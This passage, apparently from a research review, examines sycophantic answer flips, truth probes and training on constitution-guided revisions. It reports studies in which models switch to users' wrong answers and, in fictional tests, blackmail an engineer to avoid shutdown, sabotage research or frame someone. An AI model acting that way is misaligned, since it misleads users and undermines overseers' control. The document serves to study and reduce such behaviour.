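A single direction may also be too simple to describe what a principle does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six open models the same stories or images with different questions, such as what a story was about or what emotion it expressed. They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and looked for the simplest transformation that would turn the states for one question into those for another.

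Adding the same vector to every state, as a steering vector does, explained the largest share of the change for every kind of question pair, including those where one question was about the capital of France. A large common shift therefore mainly shows that the prompt has changed.

When answering a question about emotion, the models also moved the hidden states of stories with the same emotion closer together. Shifting every state by the same amount can't do this, because it leaves the distances between them unchanged. The researchers could reproduce most of the regrouping only with a transformation that mixed the dimensions of the hidden state. When they put the transformed states back into the models, the uniform shift alone made the answers more like those to the second question, and more complex transformations increased the similarity further.

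This matters for the manager's principle, which shouldn't affect every draft equally. One draft may mention travel because Maria has children, and another because she asked for a job with less of it. A single shift could make both sound milder, but it wouldn't by itself separate the stereotype from the legitimate reason. A shift could still be part of the process, since later layers might treat the two drafts differently. The experiment involved questions about stories and images, and nobody has shown that moral revision needs the same kind of regrouping.

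### Reading the state before the rewrite

Toxicity is also a narrow substitute for a principle, since a polite remark about Maria's children might score very low even if it relies on a stereotype. The biased statements that Liu and colleagues used are a closer match, but they come from the test questions and share much of their vocabulary and format. A hidden state could therefore resemble them because it concerns the same subject, whatever the model is about to answer. Researchers who probe for truth when a user pressures a model can check their probe against known facts, but there is no ready set of correct labels for checking a probe for reliance on stereotypes.

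For the hiring case, a researcher could write pairs of drafts with the same recommendation and nearly the same wording. Travel would count against Maria in both drafts, but in one because of her children and in the other because she asked to travel less. Every request would contain the same principle and end with the same words, such as "Now rewrite the answer."

The researcher would then read the hidden state at the last token of the request, before the model writes anything, so the reply can't influence the measurement. Lee used a fixed position like this for challenged answers. Since every request mentions stereotypes, a probe couldn't succeed by detecting that word. It would have to separate the faulty drafts from the sound ones, including drafts about jobs and stereotypes it hadn't seen in training.

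The researcher could test whether the model uses the information the probe detects by removing the probe's direction from the model's activations. If the model does use it, the faulty reason should remain in more of the revisions, while the revisions of sound drafts should stay about the same. Removing a random direction of the same size should not have this effect.

Reading the hidden states before the rewrite could still miss part of the process, as it did in Lee's experiments with long replies. A model might detect the stereotype only while writing its critique, so a researcher would also need to track the hidden states through the critique and the revision, keeping the text fixed and changing only the principle.

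## What happens inside the model when an answer flips

Unlike judgements about stereotypes, factual answers have correct labels. This makes them better for testing whether a model that changes its answer has changed its internal assessment or only its output.

Suppose the law requires a licence for the sales job and only Maria holds one. The model recommends her, the manager replies "I think it should be Daniel", and the model switches. Its hidden states may still contain the information that only Maria is eligible while later layers produce Daniel's name, in which case only the output has changed. Or the manager's message may have changed the model's assessment by altering how it represents the two applicants, so that anything else it wrote about them would also treat Daniel as eligible. Here, "assessment" means information about which answer is right that affects what the model writes.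 It doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.

A simple check is to ask the model next which applicant may legally do the job. If it names Maria, probably only its output changed. Most researchers have looked for the difference in hidden states instead.

### Where the preference changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models, most with about 7 billion weights, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One version of the prompt added a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that was always wrong. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. They had not answered before seeing the opinion, so the study compares two separate runs rather than following one answer as it flips.

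To find where the runs diverge, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and applies the model's last step to it, the one that turns a hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. They then rescaled the scores of the four options:

decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

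If the options score 2, 6, 3 and 4, their decision scores are 0, 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The rescaling removes the absolute size of the differences, so scores of 2.0, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.2 would give the same result.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had much of a lead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead when the user had given no opinion, but the user's answer pulled ahead when they had, and it was dominant from about layer 19.

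When the prompt contained the user's opinion, the right answer did not gain a strong lead at any layer. By this measure, the model had no settled preference for later layers to override, although the paper's title suggests that it finds the right answer and then overrides it.

To test causation, the researchers copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other. Copying from the run without an opinion lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they did this at Llama's last layer, 32, and at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, because the predictions from the two runs differed most there, although the paper elsewhere puts Llama's peak near layer 23. The last hidden state determines the next token, so replacing it comes close to replacing the answer. The same test at layer 19 would give better evidence of where the preference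 forms.

Agreement depended more on whether the opinion was stated in the first or third person than on claimed expertise. "I believe" produced 13.6 points more agreement on average than "they believe", while claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. The newer Claude and GPT models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to a source's reliability, so this weak effect of expertise may be limited to older, smaller models.

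### A signal that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that models detect the user's error and still agree. In each of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and then by how much it differed between users with right and wrong opinions. The top heads on the two lists overlapped by 40% to 87%.

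In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, silencing the shared heads raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So these heads helped the model resist a wrong user, but it judged facts about as well without them. The comparison is less informative for Qwen3-8B because its accuracy was 50% both before and after, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true.

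Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A model can represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as probably false without clearly favoring Canberra over the other options. The lists of heads also come from hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. They show that the model distinguishes right users from wrong ones, but not what happens to that information when the model defers to a wrong user.

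Training can change how often a model gives in without removing these heads. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong opinions 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which applies newer training to the same base model, did so 3.5% of the time. Of the top 72 heads, 57 were shared in the older version and 51 in the newer one. So a model's behaviour can change a lot while the part that distinguishes true claims from false ones changes little.

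### Wavering after a request to reconsider

When a user states an opinion, the model can copy it as its answer. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* by replying only "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.6% of the questions correctly at first and 49.2% after the request. It abandoned 58.8% of its right answers, and because the questions were yes-or-no, the totals imply that it also changed about two-thirds of its wrong ones. It mostly just gave the other answer, whereas a model that had reassessed each question should have kept far more of its right answers than its wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were steadier, abandoning 11.3% and 13.2% of their right answers, respectively.

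The researchers tracked the leading answer across the layers of three Llama models with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. On average, the leading answer changed 14.1% of the time after the request, compared with 8.3% when the models first answered. The models may be processing the question again, or the longer prompt may leave "yes" and "no" nearly tied. Replacing the request with a neutral message of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

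They also compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." In Llama-3-8B, the two messages produced very similar curves across the layers, with an average divergence of 0.0186, where 0 means identical. The researchers conclude that the question works much like a denial. This is plausible, but "You are right" might produce a similar curve too, so the comparison also needs a message that the model treats differently.

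Repeating the original question after "Think and answer again" lowered the share of right answers that models abandoned, from 11.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o and from 58.8% to 52.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training Llama on four examples of keeping a right answer lowered the share it abandoned to zero. Its accuracy after the request was then 70.3%, only 0.7 points above its first answers, so it was correcting only about 2% of its errors. Four examples can't have taught the model much about the questions, but they seem to have changed its response to being asked again, from usually switching its answer to almost always keeping it.

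### The objection and the answer that comes with it

A challenge often both rejects the model's answer and supplies another, as in "That's wrong, it's Canberra." *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the two. Each model answered short factual questions and then received one of several follow-ups. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, 119 of which it got right at first.

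| Follow-up | Wrong becomes right | Right becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the right answer, with no objection | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer, with no objection | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Nearly all of the repairs came from giving the model the right answer. This alone fixed 57 of the 81 errors, and adding an objection fixed only eight more. An objection alone made the model abandon most of its right answers but fixed few of its errors. The model also appeared to lose some right answers after a correct suggestion, but Tran attributes most of these losses to the answer-matching software, so they probably weren't real.

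The request to answer again also included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which would discourage corrections. But the request "Again, briefly.", which had no such instruction, fixed only four errors. Across the other models and question sets, supplying the right answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did.

Errors that survived one repetition were very stable. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 such errors. Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. Giving it the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Two preregistered replications found the same pattern in four models. Under the main scoring method, every follow-up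 that didn't include an answer fixed fewer than 15% of the errors.

Evidence from documents worked similarly. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one that lacked it fixed at most 12%, or 16% under another scoring method. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy to between 30% and 78% on questions that the four models had been getting right.

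These were requests for brief answers, mostly about facts that a model either recalls or doesn't. Lee's experiments with longer replies showed that a model can sometimes correct itself after a bare objection. This is probably easier when the model can work out the answer or choose from a list of options.

### Four confidence signals that disagree

If a flip reflected a changed assessment, measures of the model's confidence should change together. Tran tracked four such measures through the same conversations. Three of them are the confidence the model states when asked for a number; likelihood, which is the average probability of the tokens in its answer; and P(True), which is the probability of "true" when the model is asked whether its answer is true or false.

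The fourth is a linear probe on the hidden states. Tran averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the answer, put every dimension on a common scale, and fitted the probe to predict whether first answers were right. The probe then stayed fixed for the rest of the conversation. Its reading at turn *t* is

*s*ₜ = σ(*v* · *h*ₜ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *h*ₜ is the rescaled average hidden state and *v* holds the probe's weights. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum rises from −1 to 1, for example, the reading rises from 0.27 to 0.73.

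The next table shows the average change in each signal from the first answer to the second, again for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia. The first answers were 59.5% accurate.

| Follow-up | Accuracy after | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees and asks again | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
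| Objects and gives the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The model's stated confidence fell after a correct suggestion, even though its accuracy rose by 25 points. It also fell after a plain repetition, while likelihood and the probe reading rose. Researchers who measured different signals from the same transcripts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had become more or less sure. The signals disagreed in other models too, but the exact pattern is specific to this one. Phi-4's stated confidence, for instance, moved in the opposite direction after all four follow-ups.

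P(True) is the most useful of the four measures for separating the model's output from its assessment. When the model gave up a right answer for the wrong one in an objection, P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. The model gave the user's answer but, when asked about it, rated it as very probably false, as expected if its output had changed and its assessment had not. P(True) also continued to rank right answers above wrong ones after these objections, with an AUC of 0.86, while the AUCs for likelihood and the probe fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.65. However, the model may use different processing to judge an answer than to write one, so P(True) doesn't directly measure what caused the switch.

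### Persistence or truth

On the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice, the probe's reading rose by an average of 0.38 after a plain repetition. A measure of truth shouldn't rise when the answer is still wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps.

This describes that result reasonably well but fits the others less well. The reading also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one and fell when it switched from right to wrong, as a measure of truth should. The probe may respond partly to whether an answer is correct and partly to whether it repeats one already in the conversation.

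The result is also narrower than it first appeared. In all 24 combinations of model and question set that Tran counted, the probe's reading rose when a wrong answer stayed the same. But in these tests the probe had been fitted to the same questions, and on Qwen2.5-7B it perfectly separated the right first answers from the wrong ones. Readings for wrong answers therefore started close to zero, and almost any change in the hidden states would raise them.

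When Tran excluded the test questions from the fitting, the reading still rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Llama-3-8B it rose by 0.20 after a repetition and 0.12 after agreement. The other four models showed no consistent rise. In Qwen2-7B the rise was too small to distinguish from zero, in Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the reading fell, and in Qwen2.5-14B it fell after a repetition but rose after agreement. Tran also arrived at the idea of persistence by exploring the data, after one of two preregistered hypotheses failed and the other proved inconclusive. Tran never altered the hidden states along the probe's direction, so there is no evidence that this direction affects the answer.

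### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements would be better at detecting sycophantic answers. Working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, they trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and actions that people generally consider right or wrong. A probe trained on one kind usually worked well on the others.

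To study sycophancy, the researchers first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked the questions again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option, and collected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. They paired each of these with a case where the model kept its first answer. The truth probes barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUC of about 0.55.

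The probes may have failed because the model's assessment really changed, so its hidden states no longer represented the user's answer as false. Or the hidden states may still have represented it as false, but in a way these probes couldn't read. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including sycophantic answers, did well on every kind, so the hidden states still contained information that separated abandoned answers from kept ones. This gives the second explanation some support.

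The model may not have used the information in the general truth direction. When the researchers added this direction to a smaller Llama model's processing during factual questions, it slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers. Most of the directions specific to one kind of data slightly strengthened that preference, but the sycophancy direction weakened it more than the general direction did.

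This finding may be compatible with Pandey's, despite the apparent conflict. Pandey's sycophancy probes could also detect false statements, with an AUC of about 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but they were trained to separate prompts in which the user was right from those in which the user was wrong. Ying and colleagues read the model's own answer after it had given in or held firm. A model could represent the user's claim as false and still represent its own agreement quite differently from an ordinary false statement.

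Chat training seems to increase that difference. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of statement detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after. A lie detector that works on a model's factual errors could therefore miss answers the model changed to please someone.

### Corrections in the middle of an answer

Sometimes a model changes course without a message from a user. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) produced such cases in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by steering models off topic while the models answered questions such as how to calculate probability. They took the steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret.

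In one example, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards a feature for body positions. It began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on. The model restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of all its answers a later attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in under 1% of answers. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

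The researchers then found 26 features that differed between answers matched to their questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing similar random features didn't reduce corrections. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happened without them. About half the features were more active when the answer was on topic, so the set isn't a simple detector of mistakes.

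Reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart in these conditions need not mean that the model monitors its own hidden states and detects the interference. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by presenting the off-topic text, with no steering, as the start of the model's own answer. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Steering hindered correction. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded.

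The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain by the text alone. When the researchers gave the steered model a clean, on-topic passage to continue, its relevance score was 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage. The text it had written after its own corrections scored 54.5. The researchers interpret the difference between 30.4 and 54.5 as resistance to steering that recent on-topic text doesn't fully account for. But they took the corrections from episodes that, by their definition, had already improved the answer. The comparison passages had no such advantage, so selection could explain some of the difference.

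Restarts were also easier to increase than to improve. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that succeeded did not change much. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction had a similar effect. A "wait" in the middle of an answer, like an apology at the start of a critique, is weak evidence of how well the model has identified the fault.

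The control with visible text is less damaging for revision against a principle, because a model that revises its hiring advice is supposed to react to the words of its draft. The experiment is evidence against a hidden monitor, but it suggests that reading an error can be enough for a model to catch it.

### Moral answers without a truth label

If the model switches from Daniel to Maria when neither needs a licence, no label shows which recommendation was right, so most of these methods don't directly apply. Ying and colleagues used ethical statements about easier cases, such as telling a jury the correct information, where nearly everyone agrees. A probe that detects that kind of agreement may not be useful for a close choice between two applicants.

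The evidence on opinions is another reason for caution. Pandey found that agreeing or disagreeing with contested claims involved many of the same attention heads as factual errors, but that the heads wrote in a different direction. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.14 in every model tested, and silencing the heads had only small and inconsistent effects on opinions. The cosine alone would be a poor guide, since Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines predicted only moderately well whether a probe would transfer. A version that accounted for how much the hidden states vary in each direction predicted it almost perfectly.

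*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. It found that the two share a fairly unified representation in Gemma-3-12B but have more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B. A detector built on factual flips might therefore work for moral flips in one model and fail in another.

Part of any moral answer is factual, and researchers can still test that part because it can be labeled true or false. The file shows that Maria has managed a larger team, so a researcher can check whether the model still represents that as true after the manager argues for Daniel. If it does, and the new recommendation plays down her experience, then the model has changed either how it weighs that fact or what it writes.

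Tran's separation of objections from answers applies here too. "Shouldn't it be Maria?" supplies an answer and no standard, so we learn very little if the model then switches to Maria, because it could have copied her name. "Advice should not rely on stereotypes" supplies a standard without naming anyone, but with only two applicants, any objection to the advice to hire Daniel still points towards Maria.

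The probe results also show that the kind of test described earlier, in which a probe separates faulty drafts from sound ones, needs a control. The probe's reading could improve after revision because the model repaired the fault, or only because it repeated an answer already in the context. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to check that the reading stays low when the model repeats a faulty reason unchanged.

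Even a good probe could not recover an earlier assessment if the model never had one. When a model gives a sycophantic reply to a factual question, researchers can look for the correct answer inside the model. But in a close moral case, the model's verdict may vary from run to run before anyone objects. A flip from Daniel to Maria could then mean that the model had not settled on either one until it received the manager's message.

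## What changes when revised answers become training data

A developer who wants the model to leave Maria's children out of its first answers without being reminded can train it on revised answers. But a principle that shaped the revised answers may not affect how the trained model behaves later.

### From the context to the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In Constitutional AI, each example is the user's original question and a revision, without the draft, the critique or the principle. For a question *x* and a revision with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the weights to reduce

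loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁).

Each term in the loss is small if the model already gives the next token of the revision a high probability. The model wrote the revision with the draft and the principle in its context. During training, it has to predict the same tokens without them, so the weights have to supply what the context supplied.

Suppose the answer so far reads "Daniel, because". With the principle in its context, the model gives "he", as in "he knows the region", a probability of 0.80. Without the principle, it gives "he" only 0.10 and is more likely to write "Maria" and go on to mention her children. The token "he" then adds −ln 0.10, or 2.30, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.80, the token adds only 0.22, and the model no longer needs the manager's objection to write the revised answer.

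Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model's first answers match the revisions in every respect, including their faults. If 40% of drafts mention the children and revision removes the remark from 90% of those, 4% of the revisions still contain it. A model that imitated the revisions perfectly would mention the children in 4% of its first answers. It would also pick up any extra formality or caveats in the revisions, because the loss weights every token equally.

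The loss covers only the questions in the training set. A model could learn to give the revised hiring answers by never mentioning children or by giving advice that doesn't depend on stereotypes, and the loss doesn't favour either, so training doesn't determine how the model will answer a landlord who asks which of two tenants to accept when one has small children. The model also gets no practice at finding faults, unlike in Reflect-Reasoning, because the training data leaves out the faulty drafts.

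### Rewriting advice with the constitution in view

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what rewriting adds to training data. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

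Their best training set, which they call "difficult advice", contains no such scenarios. In its conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude only gives advice. The researchers produced it in six steps:

1. They divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. They generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
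3. Claude writes a first version of the user's message.
4. Claude reviews and rewrites that message, with guidance such as that real users rarely introduce themselves by name.
5. Claude answers the message, with an added instruction that encourages answers in line with the constitution and includes part of it.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

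In an example the researchers chose at random, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on defensive measures software may take without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the delay while the software waits for approval, but the approval rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a figure. It asks what caused that accident and suggests immediate automatic action only for measures that are easy to reverse.

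Training on these conversations lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%. Without step 4 the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6 it was 19%.

### Right actions and stated reasons

The researchers had first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They collected about 10,000 conversations in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had not taken the harmful option. Training on these conversations reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

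They then added instructions to the context while Claude wrote its responses, and removed the instructions before training. The best version of the instructions described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to people. Training on the responses written with that version lowered the rate to about 3%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
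|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Right actions in scenarios like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses written under the best instruction, 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same method, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without rewritten user messages | 2% |
| Difficult advice without rewritten answers | 19% |

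In a published pair of responses, neither assistant does anything wrong. The assistant given no added instruction mostly weighs its goals against each other, then rejects sabotage in a sentence about its integrity. The assistant given the instruction lists its obligations, calls changing the performance data falsifying records, and plans to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions.

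"Reasoning" here means the explanation that the user reads. Extended thinking, which the model can write out before it answers, was off in all these datasets. The examples therefore contain stated reasons, which may not reflect how the model reached its answers. Training on them still changed the model's behavior, and the difficult-advice data changed it in situations where the model had to act and not just advise.

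The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. An instruction to be open and defer to people could also change the assistant's actions. For example, the assistant might report a problem it would otherwise have ignored, and both responses would pass the judge's filter. A stricter test would delete the explanations from the responses behind the 3% result and train on the actions that remain.

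A result in the appendix fits the account of how training moves an effect into the weights. When the researchers put an instruction describing an assistant that stops at nothing to achieve its goals before well-behaved responses during training, the misalignment rate fell further. The model is less likely to behave well with that instruction in its context, so the weights probably have to change more to produce good behaviour. Leaving a helpful principle in the context should have the opposite effect, because the principle already makes the right answer likely and the weights need to change little.

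### What the rewriting step added

Training Claude on the answers from step 5 only moved its result on these tests from 22% to 19%, even though it had written those answers with part of the constitution in view. The rewritten answers must have contained something that affected later behaviour and was missing from the first answers.

It is harder to say what that was. Having the constitution in view can't be the whole explanation, because the model had it in view in both steps. The ablation therefore comes close to comparing a fresh answer written under a principle with a revision made under the same principle, a comparison most studies of revision leave out. But the two steps may have used different passages. According to the appendix, the added instruction in step 5 included a part about being safe, while step 6 used whichever section was relevant. The rewritten answers also received a second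 round of work.

Kutasov and colleagues don't report a control in which answers are rewritten without the constitution. A bare request to improve the advice might also have produced fuller, more careful answers, and in the ablation caption they describe step 6 as making the responses "higher quality". If training on such plain rewrites gave a hypothetical rate of 4%, the constitution would account for 3 of the 18 points and rewriting in general for the other 15. Rewriting against an unrelated section of the constitution, like the irrelevant-principle control described earlier, would be an even better control.

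Step 6 may also reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, because it presents the answer to the new instance as part of a conversation to review rather than as its own earlier turn.

Reading the rewritten answers may not reveal what a model will learn from them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions and varied which model had written the answers. The trained model kept a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from several other companies' models. About 540 of the questions had answers involving role-play. Using Gemini's answers for those questions alone brought the blackmail back, but dropping those questions from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

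A difference in author can't also explain the ablation, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both versions of the advice. The Gemini result is still a reason to doubt that the visible ethical arguments caused the effect. The rewritten answers could have passed on a general way of dealing with people, with the arguments being only one sign of it.

### Reciting a constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. Claude was asked to rewrite these documents and could copy a good one unchanged, but the required format began with a list of problems, so the request partly implied that each document had a fault.

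The researchers see a risk that a model could learn to recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it. To check, they compared many experimental models. Those that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about values and to blackmail less often. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content".

The correlation is modest evidence because the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and more documents could improve recall and behaviour separately. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning improved recall without improving scores on open-ended alignment questions, and say they don't fully understand why.

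Another result suggests that the models hadn't fully adopted the values. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained after training on high-quality answers and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. In the hiring case, a model could correctly report that Claude's advice avoids stereotypes and still give Maria's children as a reason not to hire her.

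### The same examples, different lessons

The landlord's question showed that one set of revised answers can support several lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which lesson a model learns. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents that discuss a model spec (a developer's description of how the model should behave) and explain the reasons behind it.

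One experiment trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents explaining why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

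The same method worked on a test like the blackmail scenarios, in which an email agent learns that the company may replace it. Training on documents and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. The advantage of adding the documents shrank with more data. At the largest amount tested, Qwen3-32B's rate was close to zero with or without the documents, provided the fine-tuning data included reasoning.

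Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other, equally long, broke each rule into many smaller ones. Both led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations did more than smaller rules to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations reduced policy misuse from 20% to 2%, compared with 12% for the smaller rules.

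These experiments trained on documents and example conversations and didn't test what revision adds, but they suggest why revised answers may not be enough alone. A developer could train one model on documents explaining that hiring advice should leave out a candidate's children because having children is no evidence of ability, and another on documents explaining that mentioning them embarrasses the company. Both models could then train on the same rewritten advice. The cheese result suggests that the first might become fairer to mothers, while the second might only state its reasons less often.

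### Which principles a trained model follows

Training on a constitution may not instil all its principles equally. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama-3 model using the 58 principles in a constitution published by Anthropic. They then had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare the trained model's answers to 300 questions with the original model's, one principle at a time.

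The trained model did best on principles about avoiding something. Its answers won 62.7% of comparisons on non-aggression and 62.0% on caution about medical advice. It did worst on broader aims, winning 24.7% on putting humanity first and 25.7% on being friendly. The researchers conclude that specific, negatively framed principles are easier for models to follow than positive, abstract ones.

Negative wording doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a principle, and this matters for the manager's principle. Eight of the ten best-followed principles are negatively framed, but so is the worst-followed one, on ethical sensitivity, at 23.3%. A negatively framed principle on respect for equality, which sounds closer to "do not rely on stereotypes", won only 34.7%.

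Across all 58 principles, the judge chose the trained model in 45.5% of comparisons, slightly less often than the original model. Yet training improved the model's results on separate safety tests, including one of how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards. The model may have become safer without following its constitution more closely, or the small judge may have been unreliable on abstract principles.

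The training method also differed from Constitutional AI's revision stage. A model chose the better of two existing answers according to a principle, and training favoured the chosen one. No model rewrote an answer, which Kyrychenko and colleagues list among their limitations. Choosing between two answers can't teach a principle that both violate, whereas a rewrite could produce an answer that satisfies it.

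### Behaviour left over from before training

Even when training works on average, the model may still give the old answer in some runs. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, looked for such answers after a related kind of training, in which a reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Software removes the policies, and a smaller model trains on the request, reasoning and answer. As with revised answers, the principle shapes the examples but isn't part of them.

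Training made the smaller models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion weights, less likely to give unsafe answers, but it did not eliminate those answers. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, they found many cases in which a model that had given an unsafe answer gave safe ones more than half the time.

To find out where those answers came from, the researchers fed each request and response through both the trained model and the same model before training. They measured the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at the last token. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, and the researchers attribute these responses to behaviour the model retained from before training.

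Sampling eight responses and keeping the one with the lowest similarity on this measure cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three collections of harmful requests, compared with taking a single response. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on other tasks. The selection still helped after a further stage of reinforcement learning, but it made almost no difference for models with ordinary instruction training.

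The selection result shows that the similarity is informative, but inheritance isn't the only explanation. Safe responses may contain more of the careful reasoning that the training taught, and the trained model would process such text differently from the original. A low score would then identify the new style of answer without showing what caused the unsafe answers. A more direct test would be to change the inherited part of the hidden state and check whether unsafe answers disappear.

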